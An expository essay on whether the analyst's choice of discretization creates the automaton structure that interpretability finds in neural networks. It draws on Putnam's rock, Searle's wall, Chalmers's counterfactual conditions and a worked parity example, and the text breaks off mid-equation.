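# Does the analyst's discretization create the structure that interpretability claims to find?

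## Automata, continuous systems and the step between them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network by finding an algorithm in its internal workings. The network's units hold continuous values, called activations, while an algorithm that a person can read has separate states or variables, such as "even" and "odd". To get from one description to the other, a researcher has to decide which activations count as the same state, a step called discretization or quantization. How much of the resulting machine comes from the network and how much from the researcher's decision is an old problem in the philosophy of computation. The problem has returned in interpretability, which has "no precise notion of a valid interpretation", according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026).

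### Finite-state automata

A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input symbol. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, write it as five items: an alphabet of input symbols, a set of states, an initial state, a transition function δ, and a set of accepting states. The machine reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state.

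The parity machine keeps track of whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It starts in "even" and follows this rule:

| Present state | Next state on reading 0 | Next state on reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even | even | odd |
| odd | odd | even |

On the string 1101, the automaton moves to odd, returns to even, stays there for the 0, and ends at odd. However long the string is, the automaton stores only its current state, not the string or the count of 1s.

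In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Kolen's *Fool's Gold*, an early critique of attempts to find automata in networks, builds on this test. The strings 11 and 0 leave the parity machine in the same state, because any further input produces the same outputs after either string. A larger machine might do the same job with four states, storing the last symbol as well as the parity. A standard procedure called minimization merges states that are the same by this test and produces the smallest equivalent machine, which is unique apart from the names of its states.

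### Dynamical systems and recurrent networks

A dynamical system consists of a state space, which is the set of all values its variables can take, and a rule that gives the next point from the current one. In one example, the rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6, then to 0.2, then to 0.4. The state space here is a continuum of points, with no built-in list of discrete states.

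An observer can make a list of discrete states by partitioning the state space, which means dividing it into regions and counting each region as one state. Cutting the interval at one half into a lower part A and an upper part B turns the run above into A, B, A, A. This does not yet give an automaton, because knowing that the system is in A does not determine which region it enters next. For example, 0.1 and 0.3 are both in A, but 0.1 moves to 0.2, which is in A, while 0.3 moves to 0.6, which is in B. A closed partition avoids this problem because all points in a region move to the same next region under the same input.

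A recurrent neural network is a dynamical system driven by input symbols. Its state is a list of activations, the hidden vector h. When the network reads a symbol a, it replaces h with h′ = f(h, a). In the simple version that Merrill and Tsilivis use, f multiplies the old vector and a vector for the symbol by matrices learned in training, adds the results, and squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. A readout then turns the hidden vector into an answer. With the symbols 0 and 1, there are two maps on the state space, and the input string determines the order in which they act. An automaton's transition function δ also takes the present state and a symbol and returns the next state, but it works on a finite set of states, while f works on a continuous space.

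A transformer, the architecture of most large language models, has no single recurrent state. For each new symbol, it computes over its whole context through a fixed number of layers, so an analyst must choose a layer and a position in the text before dividing up any activations. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) contrasts the transformer's depth-limited state with the recurrent update.

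### From activations to an automaton

The usual route from a recurrent network to an automaton dates from the early 1990s, and Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, still follow it in outline:

1. Feed the network many strings and record the hidden vector after every symbol.
2. Group the vectors with a clustering method such as k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres. Each cluster becomes a state.
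3. For every cluster and input symbol, count which cluster the network enters next, and keep the commonest destination as the transition.
4. Merge the states that no future input could tell apart.

Suppose an analyst groups the state vectors of a network trained on parity into two clusters, X and Y. In 2,500 recorded steps, the network is in X and reads a 1. It moves to Y in 2,480 of those steps and stays in X in the other 20. The procedure keeps only the most common transition for each cluster and input, so the resulting diagram is always deterministic. Here it has an arrow from X to Y and omits the 20 exceptions. Those exceptions might be noise at the edge of a cluster, or they might show that X combines vectors that the network treats differently, but the diagram looks the same in both cases.

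Ginn and colleagues handle such conflicts more carefully. Where two destinations both exceed a minimum count, they train a classifier to split the cluster. But they tune that minimum count, and the approach also requires choosing which strings to record, the clustering method and the number of clusters, k. The common justification, as *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes it, is an assumption that a network well trained on such a task groups its hidden vectors into clusters that correspond to the states of the smallest correct automaton. If this holds, reasonable settings should give the same result. Clustering alone cannot confirm the assumption, because k-means returns k clusters from any set of at least k points.

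In one variant, the analyst chooses only how close two hidden vectors must be to count as the same state. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies a network that must output the parity after every symbol of a stream. The extraction starts with a separate state for every input sequence and merges two states only when their hidden vectors overlap. If enough vectors overlap, a finite set of states remains, and every transition leads to one of them. Merrill and Tsilivis merge states in a similar way, using a threshold on the angle between vectors and requiring that both states accept or both reject.

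They recovered automata that matched their networks' answers on all seven languages of a standard benchmark. This is good evidence about behaviour but weaker evidence about mechanism, because anyone with enough input-output pairs and a limit on the number of states could work out the smallest automaton without opening the network. For some purposes this hardly matters. Ginn and colleagues want accurate, efficient automata for jobs such as inflecting words, and they train their networks towards finite-state behaviour. Kolen grants that the network's actual dynamics may be irrelevant when an engineer plans to discard the network after extracting the automaton, but they do matter when the automaton is supposed to explain the network.

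### Three ways for the analyst to supply the machine

Implementation is the relation between a physical system, or a network, and the computation that it is said to carry out. The most permissive definition is the simple mapping account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s. A system implements a machine if some mapping takes its physical states, or groups of them, to the machine's states in such a way that the physical transitions mirror the machine's transitions. For a recurrent network, let π be the function that assigns each hidden vector to a state of the automaton. The requirement is then

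π(f(h, a)) = δ(π(h), a).

The analyst can run the network for one step and then read off the state, or read off the state first and then run the automaton for one step. Both orders must give the same state. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition of the same form, called consistency, for matching networks to logic circuits.

The network determines f and the automaton determines δ, but the analyst chooses π. The worry is that an analyst with enough freedom in choosing π can make the equation hold for almost any f and δ, in which case the fact that it holds is no evidence about the network. This freedom takes three forms.

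An analyst can assign labels to a single run after the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 are labeled "0" and the other two "1", the rock has run through 0101, the output of a machine that flips its state at every step. This labeling doesn't establish what the rock would do if it were at temperature T in the evening. Putnam's later argument that any physical system runs any automaton relies on labels of this sort. Likewise, if a network produces twenty different hidden vectors on one string, an analyst can give them any twenty labels.

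Moving the boundaries of the regions may change which machine the analyst finds, even when the equation holds for every string. For example, a network's hidden vectors might form four tight clusters, one for each combination of parity and last symbol. Grouping the clusters by parity gives the parity machine, while grouping them by last symbol gives a machine that remembers the last symbol. Both partitions are closed, so the analyst has selected a machine without inventing one. The network's outputs may give a reason to prefer one grouping, since the answers of a network that reports parity don't depend on the last symbol. The case is harder when the vectors form no clusters. Kolen argues that trivial changes in how an observer divides a continuous state space can then change even the machine's complexity class, meaning the kind of memory it needs.

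A flexible map may also do the computing itself, because the equation sets no limit on how complicated π can be. If a hidden vector held only a copy of the input, a π that counted the 1s in the copy would always return the right parity. Testing on more strings exposes labels fitted to one run, but not this map, which is correct on all strings. Interpretability researchers now apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to the activations before reading off an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if this function is unrestricted.

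Naming a region is separate from drawing it, and less harmful. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) distinguishes interpretation, such as labelling a hidden vector "cat", from implementation. Once a region has been drawn, the observer can choose to call it "even" or "blue", but cannot choose whether the network leaves it on reading a 1.

### Every description, several, or one

Disputes about this worry often run together three verdicts: that every description fits a system, that several do, and that one fits best.

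If every description fits, saying that a network runs the parity machine is true but uninformative, because the network also runs every other machine. Philosophers call this position unlimited pancomputationalism. It would make computation observer-relative in a strong sense, because a system would compute something only under a description that an observer chose, and nothing in the system would favour that choice.

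The claim that several descriptions fit a system is much weaker. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) use "indeterminacy" for cases where a fixed system potentially computes several functions and no fact settles which of them it is computing. Such a system can still fail to implement most machines. Once the four-cluster network has read a 1, for example, two more 1s bring it back to the same cluster. A machine that counts 1s in threes would be in a different state after those two 1s than before them, so no labelling of the four clusters can make the network into that machine. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir point out in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects Putnam's conclusion but accepts without alarm that some systems perform more than one computation.

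Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, which is parity for strings of two symbols, and enumerated its sub-networks. Eighty-five of them reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each of these could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms by replacing internal values with those from other inputs, and both scored perfectly. These explanations compete because they give different accounts of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. This is strong evidence against a unique explanation, at least in very small networks, but it does not show that every algorithm would have passed.

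Claiming that one description fits best requires a further criterion, and Papayannopoulos and colleagues collect several from the literature: the purpose the system serves, what its states represent, and the scientist's explanatory aims. If the criterion is the scientist's aims, the uniqueness of the best description comes partly from the scientist. Choosing the smallest equivalent automaton does not settle which description is best, because two networks with the same behaviour share that automaton no matter how differently they work inside.

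### What "the model runs this algorithm" commits a researcher to

When researchers say that a model runs an algorithm, they usually mean more than that the two agree on the inputs tested so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines implementation by interventions, which set an internal variable to a chosen value to see what changes downstream. A network implements an algorithm if, after a suitable translation of its variables, interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. For the parity machine, moving the hidden vector from the "even" region to the "odd" region halfway through a string should reverse every later answer.

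Geiger and colleagues accept that this definition, with unrestricted translations, lets in the matches that Sutter and colleagues proved to exist. Even a contorted translation gives control over the network, in principle, for the cases it covers. But it may not be a guide to cases it does not cover, and Geiger and colleagues name three that researchers nearly always care about: inputs nobody has tried, the network's behaviour after further training, and tasks too open-ended to list in full. Their example is a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, that is, whether the items match in both pairs or differ in both. If the child has a general procedure for comparing relations, the child should also succeed with arrows in place of faces, provided the child can tell up from down. A lookup table for shapes and faces would give no reason to expect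 this.

There is some evidence that well-chosen variables carry over to new cases. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, which used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a model helped predict its behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as a change of currency in a question about whether a price lies between two numbers. Sutter and colleagues call causal abstraction vacuous when nothing restricts the map, whereas Geiger and colleagues keep the permissive definition but hold that some true claims of implementation explain little. The disagreement is partly about terminology, and on both views a researcher who has matched a network to the parity machine through an unrestricted map has no reason yet to expect the network to answer correctly on a longer string.

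## Putnam's argument that any physical system runs any automaton

In a short appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam published a proof that every ordinary open system realizes, or implements, every abstract finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock, a wall or a bucket of water. According to the proof, a free choice of labels is enough to make such a system run any automaton. Putnam wanted an objection to computational theories of the mind, but the proof itself concerns only implementation.

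### The proof for a rock

Putnam's example is an automaton with two states, A and B, and no inputs. It changes state at every step, so over seven steps it runs through ABABABA. Putnam aims to show that a rock does the same between 12:00 and 12:07. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the construction in detail.

Putnam assumes that the rock is never in the same maximal state twice, and calls this the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. A maximal state specifies the rock's physical make-up in perfect detail. Electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks reach every ordinary object, so some detail of the rock always differs from one moment to the next.

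Putnam next divides the period into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of all total states that the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. Let s2 be the set for the following minute, and so on up to s7. Each set is a region of the rock's state space, and no two regions overlap, because the rock never returns to an earlier state.

Putnam then builds the automaton's states out of these regions. The rock counts as being in A if its total state lies in s1 or s3 or s5 or s7, and as being in B if it lies in s2 or s4 or s6. A definition that joins regions with "or" in this way is a disjunction. Under these definitions the rock runs through ABABABA. To get a different automaton, such as one that cycles through three states P, Q and R, the analyst only has to group the regions differently:

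| Interval begins | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Two-state machine | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state machine | P | Q | R | P | Q | R | P |

The analyst's mapping π is here a list of seven entries, one for each region. Chalmers thinks some critics misread Putnam when they complain that his states change with time. Putnam uses the clock times only to pick out the regions. Each region is a fixed set of physical states, so a rock in any state in s1 would be in A at any hour.

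Putnam's argument depends on the regions not overlapping, as Chrisley points out in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*. If s2 and s3 shared a point, the rock would be in both A and B at that point, and an automaton can be in only one state at a time. Chrisley doubts that Putnam can guarantee that the regions are separate without counting the time as part of the state. Chalmers accepts the assumption, because a proof limited to systems that never repeat a state would still be a strong result. The assumption is less safe for an artificial network. A computer stores activations with finite precision, so a recurrent network that keeps reading the same symbol must eventually return to an earlier hidden vector, and the analyst must give that vector the same label both times.

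Putnam also has to show that being in A causes the rock to go into B. To do this, he uses a second principle, that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous except at isolated points. If the inside of the rock at one moment were combined with the conditions on its surface at another, the fields would be discontinuous at the surface. The surface conditions at a given moment therefore fit only one of the total states in A. A being with unlimited mathematical ability could work out which one, and could then use the laws of nature and the surface conditions at later moments to work out that the rock will be in B in the next minute.

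Chalmers objects to the use of the later surface conditions, which include everything that will reach the rock from outside during the next minute. Given that information, it is no surprise that the next state follows. Chrisley thinks Putnam's notion of causation is too weak in any case. In one of Putnam's own examples, Smith's face twitches just as Smith drops a stone on a glass. Given the boundary conditions, the twitch is enough to predict that the glass will break, so on Putnam's notion the twitch is as much a cause as dropping the stone.

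### One run, no inputs and labels chosen afterwards

An analyst can write Putnam's definitions of A and B only by referring to what the rock actually did. Chrisley objects that such definitions have no predictive value. An analyst can guarantee that the rock will be in A at 12:08 by adding whatever state it is in then to the definition of A, but this gives no information about what the rock will be like. Putnam also assumes that the rock never repeats a state, so it leaves all seven regions for good at 12:07, and the finished labelling does not apply to any later moment.

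Bishop's *Dancing with Pixies* defends labels of this kind against Douglas Hofstadter's objection that a mapping made after the fact is not science. Bishop replies that physical measurements alone don't show that 5 volts in a circuit stands for TRUE, so an engineer needs a mapping too. This is correct, but the engineer's mapping also works for computations that nobody has run yet, while Putnam's covers only the run it came from.

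The absence of inputs matters because the rock would not respond to them in the right way. Suppose an analyst labels five successive regions "even", "odd", "even", "even" and "odd", the states the parity machine passes through on the string 1101. If the string had been 1111, the parity machine would have been in "odd" after the third symbol. The string does not affect the rock, so the rock would still have entered the region labelled "even". Putnam does not extend the theorem to automata with inputs. For those, he claims only that a system implements the automaton if it has the right input-output behaviour.

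### Searle's wall

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle reaches a similar conclusion with a much less technical argument. He asserts that an ordinary wall is running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall is running every other program too.

Searle does not explain how to find the pattern. Scheutz's *Do Walls Compute After All?* summarizes a method that the philosopher Jack Copeland worked out in 1996. An analyst runs WordStar on a real computer for some number of steps and records the contents of every register (a small storage cell in the processor) at each step. The analyst then picks out parts of the wall to stand for the registers, divides a stretch of time into the same number of intervals, and lets the state of each part during an interval stand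 for what its register held at the corresponding step. Under this labelling, the wall goes through every step that the computer did.

Copeland does not accept that the wall is running WordStar. The computer did all the computing, and the labels hold only for the recorded period. They also don't specify what would have happened if the computer had been in a different state. Putnam's rock has the same weaknesses, and the wall example adds only that this kind of labelling is possible even for a program with many parts.

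Searle also argues, independently of the wall example, that computational states are "assigned to the physics" by an observer. He concedes that a tighter definition of computation, which required causal relations among the program's states, could probably rule out the conclusion that every object runs every program. But an observer would still have to assign the states. Searle contrasts computers with carburettors, which can be brass or steel but must produce a certain physical effect. On the textbook definition, anything counts as a computer if somebody can assign 0s and 1s to its states.

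This claim conflates two facts that Chrisley separates. Whether anyone has interpreted an object as a certain machine depends on the observer, but whether anyone could, under fixed conditions on what counts as an interpretation, also depends on the object. Chrisley says that many things could be interpreted as a particular Turing machine with 25 states, but vastly more could not. Chalmers likewise holds that which automata a system implements is an objective matter, even when there are several. Both replies need a definition of implementation that Searle's wall does not meet. Without one, Searle's description of computation as assigned is hard to reject.

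### What would have happened in other states

In Chalmers's definition of implementation, an automaton's transitions are rules. A leads to B if the system would go into B whenever it was in A, however it got there. Chalmers calls this a strong conditional. The weaker statement that B followed every time the system was in A only describes what happened. A system implements an automaton without inputs if a mapping covers all the automaton's states and makes the strong conditional true for every transition in the automaton's table.

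The rock fails this test even for the transitions it went through. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state outside all seven regions. Putnam's construction doesn't rule this out, because it uses only the conditions that actually held that day.

It also fails for transitions that never occurred. A four-state machine in which A leads to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A also produces ABABABA when started in A, so the rock matches it as well as it matches the two-state machine. But no physical state of the rock is labeled C or D. An analyst could give those labels to states the rock never entered. The claim that D always followed C would then be true, but only because the rock was never in C. There is no reason to expect that a rock in C would move to D.

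The rock matches a trace, which is the list of states an automaton goes through on one run. Any number of automata share the trace ABABABA. Chrisley gives the everyday example of an animation of a Turing machine on a computer screen. Each picture corresponds to a state of the machine, and the pictures come in the right order, but one picture does not produce the next. Most people would say that the screen shows a Turing machine, not that it is one.

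Putnam anticipated an objection from counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. He replied that they depend on how similar one possible world is to another, and that this kind of similarity is vaguer than the counterfactuals it is supposed to clarify. That is a fair worry about some counterfactuals, such as the claim that the rock would not have gone into B if it had not been in A. Chalmers's conditionals avoid it because they cover all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in A, however different from the actual one, just as the law of gravity covers all pairs of masses. Researchers can test these conditionals directly in a neural network by intervening on the hidden vector.

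### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows how to get around his own objection. The system must have two parts, a clock and a dial, that behave the same way whatever happens around them. The clock goes through a series of different states in a fixed order, and the dial, which has as many settings as necessary, stays at its present setting. Chalmers says most physical systems contain something that can serve as a dial, such as marks on a rock.

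Write [i, j] for the state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j. From [1, 1] the system goes to [2, 1], then to [3, 1], and so on. From [1, 2] it goes to [2, 2] and [3, 2]. For the machine with four states, the labels are these:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B | A |

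On the actual run the dial is at 1, so the system follows the top row and never enters C or D. If the dial had been at 2, the clock would have taken the system from C to D and then to A, as the machine's table requires. In both rows, every state labeled A is followed by a state labeled B. A passing cloud doesn't affect the clock, so it doesn't change these transitions. If some of the automaton's states have not yet appeared, the analyst adds a row for one of them and repeats this until every state has appeared.

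Nothing settles what the system does after the last tick in each row, so the conditionals for the final states have no support. Chalmers fills this gap with a clock that has an infinite sequence of states, and thinks that most continuous systems probably contain one. An ordinary clock face with twelve positions can run the two-state machine for ever, because twelve is even, but not a machine that cycles through five states, A to E. Twelve steps after A, the five-state machine should be in C, but the hand is back at the position labelled A.

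So the strong conditionals exclude Putnam's plain rock but allow a rock with a good enough clock and some marks on it. Chalmers attributes this to the automata, which have no inputs. Without inputs, every state has exactly one successor, so each starting state leads along a single path that ends in a loop, though separate paths may join. It is not very surprising that a clock can reproduce this. A recurrent network would contain such a clock if its hidden vector kept drifting in the same way whatever it read, and we would learn little about how the network works by matching it to an automaton on one repeated symbol.

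When an automaton takes inputs, its next state depends on both its present state and the input symbol, so a clock that ignores its surroundings cannot reproduce the branching. Chalmers eventually adds a further requirement, that the automaton's states have several parts that vary separately.

### Bishop's rejoinder

Once a program's input is known, its run no longer branches. Bishop (2002) starts from this point in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, giving up Putnam's full theorem and defending the weaker one that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of a given program running on a given input.

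Bishop uses the example of a wheel that Alan Turing described in 1950. The wheel clicks through three positions, one each second, unless a brake holds it still. Each position therefore has two possible successors, depending on the brake. If the brake stays off, a wheel that begins at position 1 goes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A simple counter, like a car's milometer, can match this sequence if counts 1 and 4 stand for the first position, 2 and 5 for the second, and 3 and 6 for the third. The counter advances reliably, so Chalmers's point about different surroundings does not apply to it.

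To show that the missing branches don't matter, Bishop compares two robots that both face a red square. The first robot's program would respond properly to any input. The second goes through the same series of states under Putnam's labels, and would do so whatever was in front of it. Bishop then deletes, at each branch in the first robot's program, the path that the robot does not follow. None of the deletions changes what happens during the run, and the program that remains is a single line of steps, as in the second robot. Bishop concludes that conscious experience cannot depend on parts of a program that never run, so if running a program were enough to produce it, every open system would have it.

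Applied to implementation, the argument would be that a system cannot stop implementing a machine by losing a transition it never uses. We can test this with the parity machine, which uses three of its four rules on the string 1101. The unused rule keeps it in "odd" when it reads a 0. Suppose we change that rule so that a 0 takes the machine from "odd" to "even". The altered machine goes through the same states as before on 1101, but on 101 it ends in "odd", while the original correctly ends in "even".

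The two machines therefore differ, and they already differed while they were reading 1101. A calculator with a broken 7 key is broken even while somebody is using it to add 2 and 2. The claim that a system implements the parity machine covers every string, so it includes the unused rule, even though Bishop is right that unused rules make no difference to the events of a run. In *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop comes close to allowing this. He considers the objection that going through the right states is not enough to recognize a string, because the system must also respond correctly to other strings. He replies that recognizing a string and having an experience are separate matters, and that sensitivity to other inputs may or may not be necessary for recognition.

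A second example of Bishop's has the same limitation. Damage to the robot's camera leaves its image memory permanently filled with a red square, so the robot reports red whatever is in front of it. But its program is intact and would produce a different report if somebody changed the stored image, so the conditionals that Chalmers requires remain. Chalmers deals with similar cases by moving the system's boundary inward, so that the stored image counts as the input.

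A researcher might want to explain only one run, such as why a network answered "odd" on 1101. Saying that it did so because its hidden vector was in the "odd" region implies that the answer would have been different if the vector had been in the "even" region, and the trace of that one run is not enough to show whether this is true.

### Whether Chalmers's reply succeeds

Scheutz thinks that objections like Chalmers's miss the central point of Putnam's construction, and tries to label the states of a wall in a way that satisfies two conditions of Copeland's. The labels must not depend on knowing the run, and they must give the right results for what would have happened had things gone differently. The wall's surface receives the input and its interior holds the state. Each step is shorter than the last, so an input string of any length fits into the period. Whatever happens at the surface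 during a step counts as the current input symbol, and the interior then gets the label that the automaton's table prescribes.

Scheutz argues that these labels are not assigned after the fact, because the rule for them covers all possible inputs in advance. The condition about other circumstances is, on this view, "vacuously satisfied", since the labelling exists only for a particular input string. This is a poor answer to Chalmers, whose strong conditionals are meant to exclude vacuous truths. Scheutz also admits that the input symbols have no systematic relation to the states of the surface, so the wall does not respond to its input in any useful sense.

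Scheutz's better point is that no real machine satisfies the conditionals in all circumstances. A personal computer, for example, stops working properly in a strong magnetic field. Chalmers leaves open whether to make an exception for extraordinary surroundings, which would require someone to decide which surroundings are extraordinary. The parity network with clusters X and Y requires a similar decision. It made the expected move in 2,480 of 2,500 steps, so the conditional from X to Y is false if read strictly. Most researchers would still want to count the network as implementing the transition, at least if they could explain the other 20 steps.

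Scheutz concludes that philosophers still need a better theory of implementation, not that Searle was right about walls. Shagrir reports in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that Scheutz later attributed the problem to how physical states are grouped. If an analyst may join any states with "or", Putnam's theorem might be revived. The clock and dial are better evidence that grouping is the problem than the wall is, because they satisfy every strong conditional and still get all their structure from the grouping. Chalmers knew of the objection that such groupings are unnatural, but set it aside for lack of an objective test of naturalness.

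Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, instead accepts unrestricted mappings as the general standard for implementation. To the objection that a bucket of water would then implement whatever program cognitive scientists might one day find in the brain, Schweizer responds, "Yes, and so what?" The conclusion that computational explanations are empty follows only if implementing the right program is enough to make something a mind, an assumption Schweizer rejects. For Schweizer, computation is a mathematical tool that people apply to physical systems for their own purposes, much like set theory or calculus, and no system has a computational structure of its own.

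The choice of mapping is restricted again when someone uses an automaton to explain a physical system. To model a drinks machine, the inputs have to be real coins, the outputs have to be real cans, and the automaton's states have to follow the mechanism that leads from coins to cans. When a program meant to describe a brain specifies a next state, the brain should enter the corresponding neural state, and an experiment could find that it doesn't. Schweizer treats implementation in practice as a matter of degree, which suits the network with 20 exceptions better than a strict conditional does.

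Schweizer and Chalmers disagree less than they seem to. Labels that come from a finished run make no predictions, so Schweizer doesn't count them as explanations and Chalmers doesn't count them as implementations. Geiger and colleagues take a position close to Schweizer's for neural networks. Chalmers still holds, and Schweizer denies, that there is a fact about which automata a system implements that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Whichever of them is right, a researcher who wants to know how a network will behave on new inputs has to run the same tests.

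Philosophers have not settled on a replacement for the simple mapping account. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) reports that many now favour accounts based on mechanisms. Shagrir argues instead that a system computes only if some of its physical quantities represent something, which excludes rocks. Shagrir still allows that every physical system could perform some computation under certain circumstances, but this claim is far weaker than Putnam's.

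## A system that only stores its inputs, read as a parity machine

A clock cannot imitate an automaton that takes inputs, because the clock does the same thing whatever the input. But a system that only stores its inputs can respond correctly to every input in every state of the parity machine, so responding correctly does not show that a system really runs the automaton.

### Storing a string in a number

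The system has one variable, x, which starts at 0. When an input bit u arrives, x moves to the average of its old value and the bit:

x′ = (x + u)/2.

This is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, fixed weights and no training. On the string 110, x goes from 0 to 1/2, then 3/4, then 3/8, which in binary are 0.1, 0.11 and 0.011. Halving a binary number shifts its digits one place to the right, and adding u/2 puts the new bit in the first place after the point. So x records the string with the latest bit first, except for any 0s at the start of the string, since x stays at 0 until the first 1 arrives.

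We can label x "even" if its binary expansion contains an even number of 1s, and "odd" otherwise. (A fraction such as 1/2 also has an endless expansion, 0.0111…, but we use the one that ends.) In binary, 3/8 is 0.011, so it is even. An input of 1 takes x to 11/16, or 0.1011, which is odd. An input of 0 takes it to 3/16, or 0.0011, which is still even.

Each step shifts the old digits and adds a new one, so a 0 leaves the number of 1s unchanged and a 1 raises it by one. The equation π(f(x, u)) = δ(π(x), u) therefore holds for both inputs at every reachable x, and the values with an even number of 1s and those with an odd number form a closed partition.

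Unlike Putnam's labels for the rock, the digit-counting rule can be written down before any run, and it applies to untried strings and to states that an experimenter sets by hand. If someone resets x from 3/8 to 1/4 (0.01 in binary, which is odd), an input of 1 then takes it to 5/8 (0.101, which is even). The system satisfies the strong conditionals that Chalmers requires, so by his standard it implements the parity machine.

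A system with the rule x′ = u/2 cannot be read as a parity machine, because it keeps only its latest bit. The strings 1 and 11 both leave it at 1/2, but the parity machine is in "odd" after 1 and "even" after 11, so no labelling of x can work. A successful match therefore shows only that the system has not lost the parity of its inputs, which is true of any system that keeps its whole history.

### Where the boundaries fall

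After three inputs, x has one of eight values:

| x | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| String read | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
| Label | even | odd | odd | even | odd | even | even | odd |

The label changes five times along the bottom row, so an analyst needs five boundaries to separate the even values from the odd ones. Strings of length 10 need 682 boundaries, and strings of length 20 need 699,050.

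Moving x up to the next reachable value flips the label about two times in three. The move adds 1 in the last binary place. A final 0 becomes 1, which flips the label. An ending of 01 becomes 10, which has the same number of 1s, so the label stays the same. An ending of 011 becomes 100, which has one fewer 1, so the label flips. In general, the label flips when the expansion ends in an even number of 1s, including zero. Half of the values end in no 1s, an eighth end in exactly two, a thirty-second end in exactly four, and so on, and the sum of these fractions approaches two thirds.

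Two nearly equal values of x are thus more likely to have different labels than the same one. A very small disturbance could change the label, but the labelling would be strange even if x were perfectly precise. The values labelled "even" have nothing in common physically and are grouped only because someone who decoded any of them and counted the 1s would get an even number.

By contrast, a latch has two positions, up and down. A 1 flips it and a 0 leaves it where it is. One boundary between the positions is enough to tell the parity of a string of any length. The latch is in the same position after the string 110 as after the string 0, so no measurement of it could reveal which string it had read. The storing system is at 3/8 after the first string and at 0 after the second, so it keeps the difference that the latch discards. The analyst then discards that difference by giving both states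 the same label.

The number of boundaries is a useful warning sign, but it depends on how the analyst measures x. If the analyst first applied an invertible function that moved all the even values to the left and all the odd ones to the right, one boundary would be enough to separate them. There is reason to prefer the original scale, because the system's own rule is simple on it, but this simplicity is not the objective test of naturalness that Chalmers found lacking.

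### What the output depends on

Suppose the system also outputs "yes" when x is at least 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This output depends only on the first binary digit of x, which is the latest bit. If an experimenter resets x from 3/8 to 1/4 halfway through a string, every later parity label flips, but no later output changes.

The system therefore does not implement a parity machine that outputs parity. However, we can define a four-state machine that tracks both the parity and the latest bit but outputs only the latest bit. The storing system implements this machine, even under a definition that requires the right outputs, because its labels update correctly and its outputs match.

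Chalmers gives a more dramatic example of the same kind. Two automata output 0 for every input, but one of them first carries out a long calculation to find out whether the input is prime. A simple system that always outputs 0 counts as implementing this prime-tester if it also records its inputs and has a dial like the one in the clock-and-dial construction. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but concludes that "it seems that we are stuck with it".

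One remedy is to ignore the record because it has no effect on the output. Chalmers considers a condition of causal relevance but is not sure it would work, since a genuine prime-tester that always outputs 0 also does calculations that make no difference to its output. Similarly, a device might contain a real latch that flips on every 1 and a display wired only to the latest bit. The latch would keep track of parity without affecting the display. So a label's irrelevance to the output is not enough to show that the analyst invented it. That irrelevance does show that parity explains none of the device's answers, which may matter more to a researcher who wants to explain a network's behaviour.

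### The same construction for any automaton

The binary record omits any 0s at the start of a string. This doesn't affect parity, but it loses information needed by a machine that tracks whether it has read an even or odd number of symbols. If the first symbol is 0, that machine must change state while x stays at 0, so no labelling of the values of x can match the machine's states.

Storing the digits 1 and 2 in base 3 solves the problem. The new rule is

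x′ = (x + u + 1)/3,

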